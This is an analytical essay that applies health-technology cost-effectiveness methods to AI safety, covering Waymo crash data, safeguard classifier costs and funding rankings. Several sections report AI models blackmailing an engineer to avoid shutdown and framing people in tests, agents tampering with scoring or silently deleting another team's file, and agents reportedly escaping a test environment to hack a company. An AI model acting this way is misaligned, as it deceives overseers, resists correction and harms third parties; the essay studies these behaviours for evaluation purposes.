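Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, has compared its cars' crash record over 271.3 million miles, up to June 2026, with that of human drivers. Its cars were in 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, against 3.77 for human drivers, a reduction of 82%. That is about 182 crashes, where human drivers would have had 1,023 over the same distance. For crashes with a serious injury or a death, the reduction was 95%, or roughly 3 crashes instead of 58.

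Waymo's crash records are not directly comparable with those for human drivers. Waymo has to report even minor contact to the federal road safety agency, while the human figures come from police reports. Waymo therefore focuses on crashes that injure someone or set off an airbag, whoever was at fault. For the human rate, it uses only passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, leaves out freeways, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its own cars drive most.

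It also raises the human rate to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that people do not report to the police. This adjustment favours Waymo. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.56 crashes per million miles and the reduction about 74%, which is smaller but still very large.

The comparator is every driver in the area, including drunk and exhausted ones. This follows the logic of NICE's established practice, because it measures the effect of adding Waymo's cars to the roads as they are. If most passengers would otherwise have taken an ordinary taxi, taxi drivers would be a better comparator, but there are no public figures on their crashes and mileage. Newer cars explain little of the difference. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than recent models.

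Waymo has a stake in these results, but the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body that American insurers fund, independently found similar ones. *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes how IIHS researchers took reports from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates and trivial events, and judged which of the remaining 736 crashes a reasonable person would have reported to the police. They kept only 22%. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers and 68% fewer reportable crashes of all kinds. The reduction in reportable crashes was 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, but in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's cars had 4% more than human drivers.

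The researchers could not do the same for Waymo's competitors, because companies have to report their crashes but not their mileage, and only Waymo publishes its mileage. Without that figure, nobody can tell whether ten crashes is a good or bad record.

Even this evidence covers only surface streets, which would matter in an appraisal. On 11 November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after three of them drove into a construction closure and another tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports the company's statement that nobody was hurt and nothing collided. The regulator also relied on a surrogate, treating the cars' behaviour near roadworks as a sign of crashes to come. This seems reasonable, since waiting for enough freeway injuries to analyse would have meant allowing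 the harm the ban was meant to prevent.

The 82% is also an average over many versions of the software. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Sataua that constant changes make it hard to draw firm conclusions about the cars now on the road. Waymo replies that it has driven most of its miles recently, and that splitting them by version would leave too few in each group for a reliable comparison.

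The effect on deaths is harder to measure. American drivers cause a little over one death per 100 million miles, so average human drivers would have caused only three or four deaths over the distance Waymo has driven. Waymo accepts that this is not far enough to show a difference. A company with one of the largest safety records in AI can therefore measure its effect on injuries, but not yet on deaths or on events that happen once in a generation.

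A regulator deciding whether to allow driverless taxis on city streets can directly use the estimate of about 3.1 fewer injury crashes per million miles. The estimate is less useful for pricing a single safeguard. To value the remote staff who help vehicles when their software can't resolve a situation, for example, Waymo would have to compare its cars with and without that help.

### A better score without better behaviour

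For most AI safeguards, the main evidence is a test score. *Teaching Claude Why*, by Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), gives an unusually clear example of how such a score can mislead. Anthropic's Claude models had sometimes behaved very badly in fictional dilemmas, for instance by blackmailing an engineer who was about to shut them down. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved 22% of the time on average across three tests of this kind, which covered blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

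The researchers first trained the model on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant resisted the temptation to misbehave. The rate of misbehavior fell only to 15%. When the example answers also reasoned about the ethics, it fell to about 3%, and with a larger set of such examples, to about 1%. Judged by the test alone, the last version had removed roughly 95% of the misbehavior.

But training on cases like the test did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which put the model in other situations. Kutasov and colleagues consider this kind of training risky, because it makes misbehaviour harder to detect without making it much less common. They saw a similar pattern in a released model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on such dilemmas. It almost never resorted to blackmail in the test, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more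 often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training.

The researchers also trained the model on conversations they wrote, in which the user faces a dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. With 3 million tokens (short pieces of text) of these conversations, the model scored as well on the original tests as it had with 85 million tokens of test-like dilemmas. It also had the best overall result on a broader assessment of misbehaviour.

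An appraiser who saw only the original tests would have concluded that the two kinds of training worked equally well and differed only in cost. This is why NICE is cautious about drugs that work in different ways. An improvement in a surrogate can come with a large benefit or very little, depending on how the treatment produced it.

The broader audits are more convincing than the original tests, but they are also surrogates. Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* describes such evaluations as "only proxies for real-world misalignment". In NICE's terms, the case for them rests mostly on plausibility. Nobody has compared a range of training methods on both audit scores and harm to users, as the strongest level of evidence would require.

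Safety engineers in other industries rely less on the final test. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that aircraft are safe because of engineering decisions made throughout their development, and that tests such as firing birds at an engine are only part of the evidence for their safety. They want AI developers to gather evidence over a system's whole life, from the choice of training methods to its retirement. Such evidence would make it more believable that a good test score reflects good behaviour, but it would not provide the estimate of deaths prevented that a cost-effectiveness ratio needs.

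### What a cheating rate implies

Keeping test questions secret removes the simplest way to inflate a score, which is to train on those questions. Gray Swan, an AI security company, keeps its questions secret for this reason, although developers can still train on similar ones. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, includes a test of how often AI agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, for example by editing files and running programs.

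*OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes a test of AI agents in 25 scenarios across 11 software environments, with each variant repeated five times. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring system or crossing a boundary that the agent should have respected. One agent that had to free up space on a shared system deleted a large file another team was still using and did not report it. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

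These differences are large enough that a company should consider them when choosing an agent. But the score is an average over scenarios, so 4% could mean that a model cheats occasionally in every scenario, or always in one scenario out of 25 and never in the others. The second model's cheating wouldn't affect a company that never gives its agents that kind of task.

To get from a rate to a loss, an appraiser needs at least three more numbers:

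expected loss = number of tasks × cheating rate × share of cheating that gets past checks × average loss per case

Suppose a company gives its agents 100,000 tasks a month and is choosing between two models. The rates in the table are in the range Gray Swan found, and the other figures are invented.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating rate | 0.8% | 8% |
| Tasks with cheating | 800 | 8,000 |
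| Share that gets past checks | 50% | 5% |
| Average loss per case | $1,000 | $100 |
| Expected loss per month | $400,000 | $40,000 |

A model could cheat a tenth as often as another and still do ten times as much damage if it is more capable, and therefore better at hiding what it does and more likely to have access to something valuable. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain’s safety institute tried to cheat*, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns that the consequences of cheating could grow as models become more capable, even if the cheating rate stays constant.

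The measured rate depends on how the behaviour is defined and detected. In its cybersecurity tests, AISI counts an agent as cheating if it goes outside the permitted scope or does something the rules explicitly forbid. AISI uses another AI model to read the records, and treats the results as minimum estimates because that model may miss some cases. A rate from these tests and one from Gray Swan's would need some conversion before they could be used in the same calculation.

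Incident records provide a partial check on the later stages. *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its limits and deceived someone, and 5 in which it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer inspection. No agent managed to disable monitoring or erase the logs in any of these cases, so ordinary monitoring could have caught them all. This is encouraging evidence for monitoring, but it only shows what monitoring could catch if somebody applied it and read the results. At least 18 of the incidents come from evaluators' own tests rather than everyday use.

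The collection has the same weakness as the crash reports of Waymo's competitors, because nobody knows how many tasks the agents completed without trouble. Single events can still show that a surrogate measures something real. In July 2026, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a group of OpenAI agents broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test. The agents cheated much as agents do in Gray Swan's scenarios, but the victim was a real company.

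A developer could measure fairly cheaply how a safety measure affects its agents' behaviour in use. It could switch on a new monitor for a random half of the agents' tasks, then have reviewers check a sample from each half for damage. This would be close to a clinical trial, and with hundreds of thousands of tasks a month it could detect quite small effects. It would work for harms such as deleted files and faked results, but it couldn't show whether the monitor prevents a kind of disaster that no agent has ever caused, because reviewers would find no cases in either half.

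### Asking experts about harms that have never happened

HTA analysts also sometimes lack data, for instance on how long a new treatment's effect lasts. In such cases, NICE accepts expert judgement, preferably from a structured exercise. The survey of 272 experts on AI risks was an exercise of this kind. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own.

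Saeri and colleagues held the three rounds between September and November 2025 with experts from 37 countries, 214 of whom completed all three. The experts rated only the risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. For each risk, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic.

They did this once for business as usual and once for a scenario called "pragmatic mitigations", in which organisations and governments make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. Mean severity fell for every risk, by between 0.36 and 0.53 points on the five-point scale. The chance of a catastrophe fell by about 10 percentage points for dangerous capabilities (to 12%) and for competition between developers (to 7%). Each of the 24 risks still had at least a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe.

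It is tempting to treat the fall of roughly half a point as the benefit of safety measures, in the way that a trial might show a drug lowering blood pressure by 10 points. But a point on this scale does not correspond to any fixed amount of harm. On the survey's scale, "substantial" harm means up to 99 casualties, "severe" harm means up to a million deaths, and "catastrophic" harm means more than that. Here are two ways for the mean to fall by 0.4, with illustrative death tolls for each level:

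| Change in the experts' probabilities | Fall in mean severity | Expected deaths avoided |
|---|---|---|
| 40 percentage points move from severe (1,000 deaths) to substantial (10 deaths) | 0.4 | 396 |
| 10 percentage points move from catastrophic (1 million deaths) to negligible (no deaths) | 0.4 | 100,000 |

The second change is about 250 times as valuable as the first, although the mean score is the same. Statistical tests don't reveal this difference. The fall was statistically significant for all 24 risks, but this shows only that the experts consistently expected safety measures to help.

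The change in the probability of catastrophe is a better starting point, because it at least refers to an event. It still can't be divided by a cost, because the scenario doesn't specify one. Saeri and colleagues kept the description short because they worried that a figure such as a share of national income would sway the experts' answers without meaning much to them. They acknowledge that different experts may have imagined different policies, and that the largest falls may be partly due to the highest risks having the most room to fall.

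The starting level of risk is also uncertain. In earlier forecasting tournaments, estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 ranged from 0.01% to 0.35%. Those tournaments defined catastrophe much more strictly, as roughly 800 million deaths, so the figures are not directly comparable. But specialists in a risk often give higher probabilities to extreme outcomes than experienced forecasters do, and people who worry about AI may be more likely to answer a survey about it. If the true risk were 0.35%, no set of safety measures could lower it by 10 percentage points.

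Saeri and colleagues suggest a further Delphi study on the effectiveness of individual measures. That would be much closer to what an appraiser needs, especially if it included questions whose answers could be checked later. For example, experts could estimate how many of 1,000 real attempts to misuse a model a particular filter would stop, and the developer could eventually compare their estimates with its records. Experts whose estimates were accurate would deserve more trust on questions that can't be checked.

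### Modelling a safeguard step by step

A causal risk model breaks a harm into steps and estimates each one separately, much as an economic model in HTA moves patients through stages of a disease. Experts may find it easier to judge a single step than the whole path to disaster, and data can replace their judgement wherever data exist. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, use a model with only three parts:

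expected loss = probability of failure × probability that the failure leads to harm × average size of the harm

The chance that a failure causes harm depends on how far the system acts without human control. Srivastava and Sah argue that organisations spend too much on preventing failures and too little on stopping failures from turning into harm. A safeguard such as human approval lowers the chance that a failure causes harm but doesn't change the chance of the failure itself.

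Srivastava and Sah use the example of Knight Capital, an American trading firm. On 1 August 2012, it installed new software that accidentally reactivated old code, and it lost $440 million in 45 minutes. They put the largest possible loss at $500 million and the probability that a failure would lead to harm at 0.9, then work backwards from the actual loss to get a 0.98 probability of failure.

They consider a kill switch that halts trading within five minutes, combined with human approval for unusual orders. They assume that this would lower the probability of harm after a failure from 0.9 to 0.15. The expected loss would then be 0.98 × 0.15 × $500 million, or about $74 million, which is 83% less than the actual loss. They also assume that better testing before installation would lower the probability of failure from 0.98 to 0.1, which would reduce the loss by 90%.

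This has the form that an HTA committee would want, with a named safeguard, a comparator and an effect in dollars. But the 83% comes almost entirely from one assumption, because lowering a number from 0.9 to 0.15 is a reduction of 83% whatever the other numbers are. The 0.9 is itself a rating of how automated the firm's trading was, which Srivastava and Sah then use as a probability. The 0.98 is even less secure, since it treats a single terrible day as the normal result of installing software. The table shows what happens to the value of the safeguard if these numbers change, with the largest possible loss fixed at $500 million:

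| Probability of failure | Probability of harm after a failure, with the safeguard | Expected loss without the safeguard | Expected loss with the safeguard | Saving per installation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 0.15 | $441 million | $73.5 million | $367.5 million |
| 0.98 | 0.45 | $441 million | $220.5 million | $220.5 million |
| 0.01 | 0.15 | $4.5 million | $0.75 million | $3.75 million |
| 0.01 | 0.45 | $4.5 million | $2.25 million | $2.25 million |

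Srivastava and Sah consider safeguards costing $1 million to $5 million a year clearly worthwhile at this level of risk, and in the first two rows they are. If only one installation in a hundred fails and the firm makes one major installation a year, the saving is in the middle of that range, and the safeguard might not pay for itself. The percentage reduction is the same in the first and third rows, so a developer who reported only the percentage would leave out the number needed to judge whether the safeguard is worth its cost.

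The model can give better estimates where a step can be physically measured. Knight Capital lost its money over 45 minutes. If the losses built up evenly, a switch that worked after five minutes would have limited them to about $49 million, a reduction of 89%. This rough check uses the length of the incident instead of an assumed probability, and suggests that 83% is not unreasonable for a switch that works. The firm could also test the switch and time it. A model of people losing control of an advanced AI system would need to estimate how long the system could act before anyone noticed and how likely it would be to let them stop it, but there is no past incident of that kind on which to base either estimate.

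## Costs, and ranking one measure against another

To calculate a cost-effectiveness ratio, an appraiser has to estimate a safety measure's cost as well as its benefit. The cost should be easier to estimate than the effect on a disaster that has never happened, because a company knows its payroll and computing bill. But much of the cost of a safeguard falls on people outside the company, such as a chemistry student whose harmless question goes unanswered, and doesn't appear in the company's accounts.

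### What a deployed safeguard costs

Some of the most detailed public figures concern Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, AI systems that check conversations with Claude for help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives figures for two versions. The first, from 2025, raised computing costs by 23.7% and led Claude to refuse an extra 0.38% of harmless requests. According to *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), the paper on the second version, these drawbacks made the first hard to deploy.

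Anthropic then tried a more accurate classifier, but it needed 50% more computing power. The final design avoids most of that increase by checking conversations in two stages. The first check covers every conversation and needs very little computing power because it reuses calculations Claude has already made. Only suspicious conversations go on to the second classifier, which needs more. Anthropic estimates that the system adds about 1% to the computing power required. In a month of use with Claude Sonnet 4.5, it refused 0.05% of harmless requests.

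To put this in money terms, suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on computing and receives 10 billion harmless requests, and that each wrong refusal costs a user $2 in wasted time. The percentages in the table are Anthropic's, and the other figures are invented.

| | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | 23.7%, or $237 million | 1%, or $10 million |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.38%, or 38 million | 0.05%, or 5 million |
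| Cost to users | $76 million | $10 million |
| Total | $313 million | $20 million |

An appraisal based on the first version's costs would have been wrong by a factor of about 15 a year later. Drug prices also fall, typically when a patent expires, but NICE can usually predict this.

Anthropic did not find the first version's rise in refusals statistically significant, so some of the $76 million may be due to chance. The rise could also be real, since with 10 billion requests a year, a difference too small to show up clearly in a test can waste tens of millions of dollars' worth of people's time.

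The refusal rates are low partly because these classifiers covered a narrow range of topics. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it added classifiers for cybersecurity and for most of biology and chemistry, where ordinary requests are much harder to tell from dangerous ones. If a request sets off a classifier, a weaker model answers it instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. That figure isn't comparable with the 0.05%, because a session can contain many requests, some of the diverted requests may have been dangerous, and the user normally still got an answer.

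The loss from diverting a request depends on how much worse the substitute answer is. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes independent tests of Fable 5, including Agents' Last Exam, where the model passed 22.8% of the tasks it handled itself and the pass rate on diverted tasks was 17.6%. The diverted tasks may have been harder. But if Fable 5 would have passed 22.8% of those too, the safeguards lowered its overall score by less than one point, to 22.0%. The loss was far larger on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, where accuracy fell from 93% to 56%. An average over all users would hide this loss, because most people rarely ask such questions.

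The next version allows the best comparison because Anthropic offers the same underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5.1 has the full safeguards, and Claude Mythos 5.1, for vetted users, has fewer. Vellum reports that Mythos scored 60.9% and Fable 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of long computing tasks. The extra safeguards therefore reduced the number of tasks completed by about one-twelfth. The blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, treats this five-point gap as the performance given up for safety, and notes that the tasks were unrelated to cybersecurity.

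This is close to ideal evidence of cost for an appraiser, because the model is the same and only the safeguards differ. However, the gap reflects an earlier and less precise set of cyber safeguards, so it may overstate the loss from the current ones. A long task also gives a classifier many chances to interrupt, so the loss on short, everyday questions is probably smaller.

### Benefits that users give up

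Biologists have lost more than most users. Fable 5 launched with almost all biology requests blocked, including everyday questions about symptoms and test results. Anthropic retrained the classifier in August 2026, and its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that about 85% fewer biology requests then went to a weaker model. But the system still diverted requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design, so Fable 5 remained unusable for professional biology research and drug development.

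An 85% fall in interruptions may therefore reduce costs by much less than 85%, because the remaining interruptions affect some of the most valuable work. Anthropic says that its protein designers accelerated parts of drug design about tenfold with Mythos 5. This is a company's estimate for its own product, but if it is even roughly right, blocking one professional could cost more than blocking thousands of people with questions about their blood tests. Part of the loss would be to patients' health if the block delayed a useful drug. An appraiser who counted the deaths from biological weapons that a safety measure prevented would have to subtract the deaths it caused by delaying medicines.

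Vetting users can reduce this cost. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) invites organisations in biomedical research and cybersecurity to apply for the less restricted model. Vetting also has costs, including the time applicants and staff spend on applications and the work lost by researchers who would have qualified but never applied.

### Staff, delay and compliance

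In the month before it launched Fable 5, Anthropic doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on its safeguards by moving people from other teams, according to *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026). Their salaries are a poor guide to the cost. If good engineers are scarce, the company loses whatever they would otherwise have built, which may be worth much more than their pay. The same problem arises in HTA when a new treatment needs specialist nurses whom a hospital cannot quickly replace.

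Delay can cost more than any of this, because it affects every user. Anthropic considered holding Fable 5 back until its biology classifier was more precise, which it estimated would take weeks or months. It instead released the model with a very broad classifier. If biology accounts for 5% of the model's value to users, blocking all of it for two months would cost a twentieth as much as withholding the whole model for that time. Biologists would be no better off than under a delay, but everyone else would get the model on time.

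Compliance can also cost far more than the paperwork. On 12 June 2026, three days after the launch, the US government imposed export controls that required Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Most users did not get Fable 5 back until 1 July. American users, whom the rule did not target, also lost access for nearly three weeks. During the suspension, Anthropic also trained a new cybersecurity classifier that flags more harmless requests in routine coding.

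Business customers have also had to accept that Anthropic now keeps their data for 30 days when they use its most capable models, so that it can look for misuse that develops over many requests. A law firm or hospital that has promised to keep its records confidential might have to sign new contracts or go without the model.

### Whose costs count

AI safety has no equivalent of NICE's reference case to specify whose costs count, and the total can vary greatly depending on whose are included. The next table extends the earlier example, using the second version of the classifiers. The figures for staff, lost sales and compliance are invented.

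| Yearly cost | Developer | Government | Society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extra computing | $10 million | none | $10 million |
| Safety staff | $15 million | none | $15 million |
| Harmless requests refused | $1 million in lost sales | none | $10 million in users' time |
| Reports and inspections | $4 million | $3 million | $7 million |
| Total | $30 million | $3 million | $42 million |

The lost sales are not counted as a cost to society because the customers take their money to a rival, which gains what the developer loses. Fees for blocked requests matter to the user, but for society they also only move money from one party to another. As of September 2026, Anthropic charged for some requests that its classifiers stopped before Claude had answered, including those stopped by the biology classifier, but not for others. The time wasted on a blocked request is a real loss whether or not the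 user is charged.

A government that counted only its own spending would find almost any safeguard cheap, including a long delay, while a developer would lose revenue from a delay immediately. The source of the computing power for safety research also matters. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that can take this computing power from customers or from research on more capable models, and measures the loss in both cases by the services that customers lose.

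The choice of perspective can also change which measure looks better. Suppose a broad filter costs the developer $5 million and its users $50 million, while outside testing costs the developer $20 million and its users nothing. If both prevent the same harm, the developer will prefer the filter, although testing costs society $35 million less. For a regulator, the societal perspective is probably the right default, with each group's costs listed separately. A funder with a fixed budget also needs to know how much of the cost it would have to cover.

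### Ranking two measures

Once the appraiser has chosen a perspective, ranking measures seems to require only dividing each one's cost by the percentage points of risk it removes, where a percentage point is one hundredth of the original risk. In an invented example, measure A costs $40 million and removes 50% of a risk, and measure B costs $60 million and removes 40% of the same risk.

| Situation | Points removed | Cost per point |
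|---|---|---|
| A alone | 50 | $0.8 million |
| B alone | 40 | $1.5 million |
| B added after A | 20 | $3 million |
| A alone, if its true effect is 10% | 10 | $4 million |

In the first two rows, A is the better buy. If the funder then adds B, only half of the original risk is left, and 40% of that half is 20 points. B's total cost is the same, so its cost per point doubles to $3 million.

Someone promoting the two measures as a package could hide this. Together they cost $100 million and remove 70 points, or about $1.4 million per point, which looks better than B alone. If the funder's threshold is $2 million per point, A and the package both pass, but adding B to A does not. HTA analysts avoid this mistake by comparing each option with the next best one, rather than comparing everything with doing nothing.

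The 20 points also depend on the assumption that B works as well on the attacks A misses as on the attacks A stops. Out of 100 attempted attacks, A might stop 50 and B might stop 40. If B's 40 are all among A's 50, adding B achieves nothing. If B's 40 are all attacks that A would miss, the two together stop 90, and B still costs $1.5 million per point. Two filters trained on the same examples are likely to miss the same attacks, while a filter and a rule about who may use the model probably overlap less. A ranked list cannot show this overlap, so a funder needs to appraise combinations, at least for the few measures it is seriously considering.

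Now suppose A's true effect is 10%. A then costs $4 million per point, so B becomes the better choice at $1.5 million. Even if B had excellent evidence from a randomised trial, its rank would still depend on the weak estimate for A. Anthropic's training on test-like dilemmas showed that this worry is realistic.

A and B cost the same per point if A removes about 27% of the risk, since $40 million divided by 26.7 is $1.5 million. A study therefore needs to establish only whether A removes more or less than that, not its exact effect. An error in A's cost would have to be quite large to change the ranking. If A removes half the risk, its cost could rise from $40 million to almost $75 million before B became cheaper per point.

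### Ranking programmes by research years

The closest existing attempt at such a ranking is probably a set of models that the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), an American non-profit, commissioned in 2023. CAIS wanted to compare programmes that bring people into AI safety research or steer existing researchers towards it. The models' unit was the quality-adjusted research year (QARY), which resembles the QALY in name and structure.

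One QARY is a year of full-time work, 40 hours a week for 50 weeks, by a research scientist of average ability in machine learning. The definition assumes the scientist works now, at peak productivity, on a topic as relevant to safety as adversarial robustness (making models reliable against inputs designed to fool them). The models that use QARYs convert other kinds of work into this unit. A professor's year counts as ten years of a scientist's work, and a doctoral student's or engineer's year counts as a tenth of one. Research on trojans, hidden triggers that make a model misbehave, counts ten times as much as research on adversarial robustness.

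For each participant, the models multiply these weights together and add up the results over a career:

QARYs per participant = type of researcher × ability × sum over the career of (research time × relevance of topic × productivity × time discount × chance of staying in AI)

The models include a comparator because the benefit of a programme is the total QARYs with it minus the total without it. In a simplified example, a programme spends $200,000 on ten undergraduates who would otherwise do nothing relevant to safety. With the programme, each has a 2% chance of becoming a research scientist and working on adversarial robustness for 58 years. Each student therefore adds 0.02 × 58 = 1.16 QARYs on average, so the programme adds 11.6 QARYs at about $17,000 each.

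The full models produced the following results, with the cost per QARY calculated here from the published totals:

| Programme | Cost | QARYs gained | Cost per QARY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas Fellowship, for high school students | $9 million | 43 | $209,000 |
| Summer course for undergraduates | $330,000 | 6.4 | $52,000 |
| Funding one doctoral student for five years | $250,000 | 8.7 | $29,000 |
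| University student group | $350,000 | 50 | $7,000 |
| Funding one talented scientist for a year | $500,000 | 84 | $6,000 |
| Undergraduate research stipends | $50,000 | 17 | $2,900 |
| Prize for detecting trojans | $65,000 | 26 | $2,500 |
| Workshop at a major AI conference | $110,000 | 360 | $310 |
| Social event at the same conference | $5,200 | 150 | $35 |

The best ratio, about 6,000 times as good as the worst, is for a social event that cost roughly $15 per guest. The models assume that the event made the guests' later research very slightly more relevant to safety for many years. Because there were many guests, and professors count tenfold, this tiny change adds up to 150 years of research. If the event did not change the guests' research, its benefit was close to zero. CAIS did not conclude that it should stop running workshops and prizes, partly because socials are hard to expand.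 A second event for the same researchers would add much less than the first, just as measure B adds less after A.

Time discounting has an equally strong effect. In the models, research a year from now is worth 20% less than research today, on the grounds that early researchers shape a growing field. At that rate, one year of research now is worth about six years of research eight years from now. At NICE's 3.5%, it would be worth about 1.3 years. The Atlas Fellowship's participants were still at school, and its estimated benefit fell from 3,100 QARYs to 43 once the models included discounting, changes in productivity and people leaving AI. Someone who thinks safety research will be more useful later, when researchers can study more advanced models, would rank student programmes much higher.

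Commenters mostly challenged the weights. One asked how funding one scientist for a year could produce 84 years of research. The reply was that the model assumes a scientist with ten times the average ability, working on a topic with ten times the relevance, which gives 100 before discounting. Another commenter could not find the tenfold ability in the published code. A third asked how CAIS had estimated the differences in ability, which main inputs came from evidence such as participant surveys and which from its own views, and whether the results had changed its spending. CAIS had already described most assumptions in the student models as first guesses that it later adjusted for consistency.

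The comments also show a benefit of publishing a model, because critics could object to a particular number instead of the whole idea. NICE gets the same benefit by requiring models it can open and run. A QARY measures work put into safety rather than harm prevented. CAIS chose this measure because estimating the effect on catastrophe would have required strong assumptions about what research achieves. In HTA terms, the QARY is a surrogate outcome with no measured link to the final one. It also gives no value to the work of politicians or lobbyists, so it cannot be used to rank a research grant against a campaign for a new law.

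### Why AI safety has no GiveWell

GiveWell, an American charity evaluator, publishes estimates of how much good a donation does at charities such as those that distribute malaria nets. Trazzi (2025), in *Is There An AI Safety GiveWell?*, asked whether anyone had done the same for AI safety. He wanted to be able to say, for example, that a $10 million donation would cut the risk of extinction from AI by 2035 by 0.01% to 0.1%. If those are percentage points, each point of risk reduction would cost $100 million to $1 billion. A range that wide could be used to tell excellent charities from useless ones, but not to rank two reasonably good ones.

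Michael Dickens replied that there is no AI safety GiveWell, and that nobody could produce such a figure with anything close to GiveWell's rigour. Rough estimates are possible, but they require inventing uncertain inputs that readers will dispute, and changing those inputs can completely change the results. Dickens still thinks people should make more of them, and had recently made one for a test of how AI models treat animal welfare. Another commenter then pointed out that the test had cost about a tenth of what he assumed. Estimates of future benefits are likely to be much less accurate than this estimate of a cost that had already been paid.

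Claire Zabel, who worked on AI safety at the funder Open Philanthropy and had previously worked at GiveWell, added that estimates go out of date too quickly. A research area can fall out of fashion within a few years, and an election can ruin the prospects of a group that works with one party. GiveWell can rely on studies that took many years to complete, longer than most of the AI safety field has existed. Zabel also thought fewer small and medium-sized donors would act on the results.

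Other obstacles are social. A commenter from Manifund, a platform for funding charitable projects, observed that people in AI safety mostly know one another and share their opinions privately, so anyone who publishes a harsh assessment has to be able to tolerate disapproval. Large funders also have little reason to publish their assessments. Longview Philanthropy, which advises people who want to give more than $100,000 a year to AI safety, does use cost-effectiveness estimates, but it uses them to advise donors. NICE has less of this problem because publishing its reasons is part of its job.

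Nothing of similar breadth seems to have replaced the CAIS models. When asked in April 2026 what it had published since the exchange, Manifund cited a cost-effectiveness analysis of people who make YouTube videos about AI safety and said it had no others planned.

Neel Nanda suggested a more modest approach, in which analysts state their assumptions about the world, then estimate what an extra million dollars would achieve if those assumptions were true. The foundation with £10 million could do this for its two proposals. It might rank them once on the assumption that the main danger is AI that deceives its developers, and again on the assumption that the main danger is people misusing AI. If the same proposal came first both times, the foundation could fund it without deciding which danger is greater.

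## How much a reduction in risk is worth

If the foundation ranks the same proposal first under both assumptions, it knows which one to prefer, but it still needs a threshold to judge whether that proposal is worth £10 million. Economists use "threshold" for two different quantities, and most arguments about NICE's range come from confusing them.

### Displaced care and willingness to pay

A threshold can measure opportunity cost, which for the NHS means the cost per QALY of the care a new drug displaces. Economists can estimate this from records of spending and deaths. A threshold can also measure willingness to pay, the most society would give up for a QALY. This depends on people's preferences and doesn't measure how productive the health service is.

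In England, willingness to pay for a QALY is much higher than what it costs the NHS to produce one. *Avoiding opportunity cost neglect in cost-effectiveness analysis for health technology assessment* cites an estimate that the NHS gains 773 QALYs from every extra £10 million, or one for every £12,936. The Treasury values a QALY at £70,000 in its guidance on public spending, according to *Why the government must urgently raise the NICE cost-effectiveness threshold*, in which the ABPI argues the drug industry's case for a higher threshold.

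The table shows what happens if the NHS takes £10 million from other care to pay for a new drug:

| Cost per QALY of the new drug | QALYs the drug gains | QALYs lost elsewhere | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| £12,936 | 773 | 773 | 0 |
| £25,000 | 400 | 773 | −373 |
| £35,000 | 286 | 773 | −487 |
| £70,000 | 143 | 773 | −630 |

If the NHS pays £70,000 per QALY (a year of healthy life) for a drug out of a fixed budget, it loses more than five QALYs for each one it gains, even if people sincerely think a year of healthy life is worth that much. The Treasury could avoid this loss by giving the NHS an extra £10 million, but the money would still be better spent on ordinary care than on the drug.

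Estimates of the cost per QALY of displaced care are uncertain. Zamora and Towse (2022) list four studies with figures from £5,000 to £18,317, all below NICE's range. *Beyond the Margin* suggests that if the NHS doesn't target its cuts at the least productive care, the true figure could be closer to the average cost of a QALY, which may be above £35,000. This is possible, but the lower estimates come from comparing actual spending and deaths, so they should already reflect much of the effect of poorly targeted cuts.

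### Why NICE's range went up

For over 20 years, NICE used a range of £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. According to *Politicised Changes to the NICE Threshold Risk Making Cost-Effectiveness Analysis Performative* (Vallejo-Torres, Edney and colleagues, 2026), the range came from the judgement of NICE's founders at a time when no estimates of displaced care existed.

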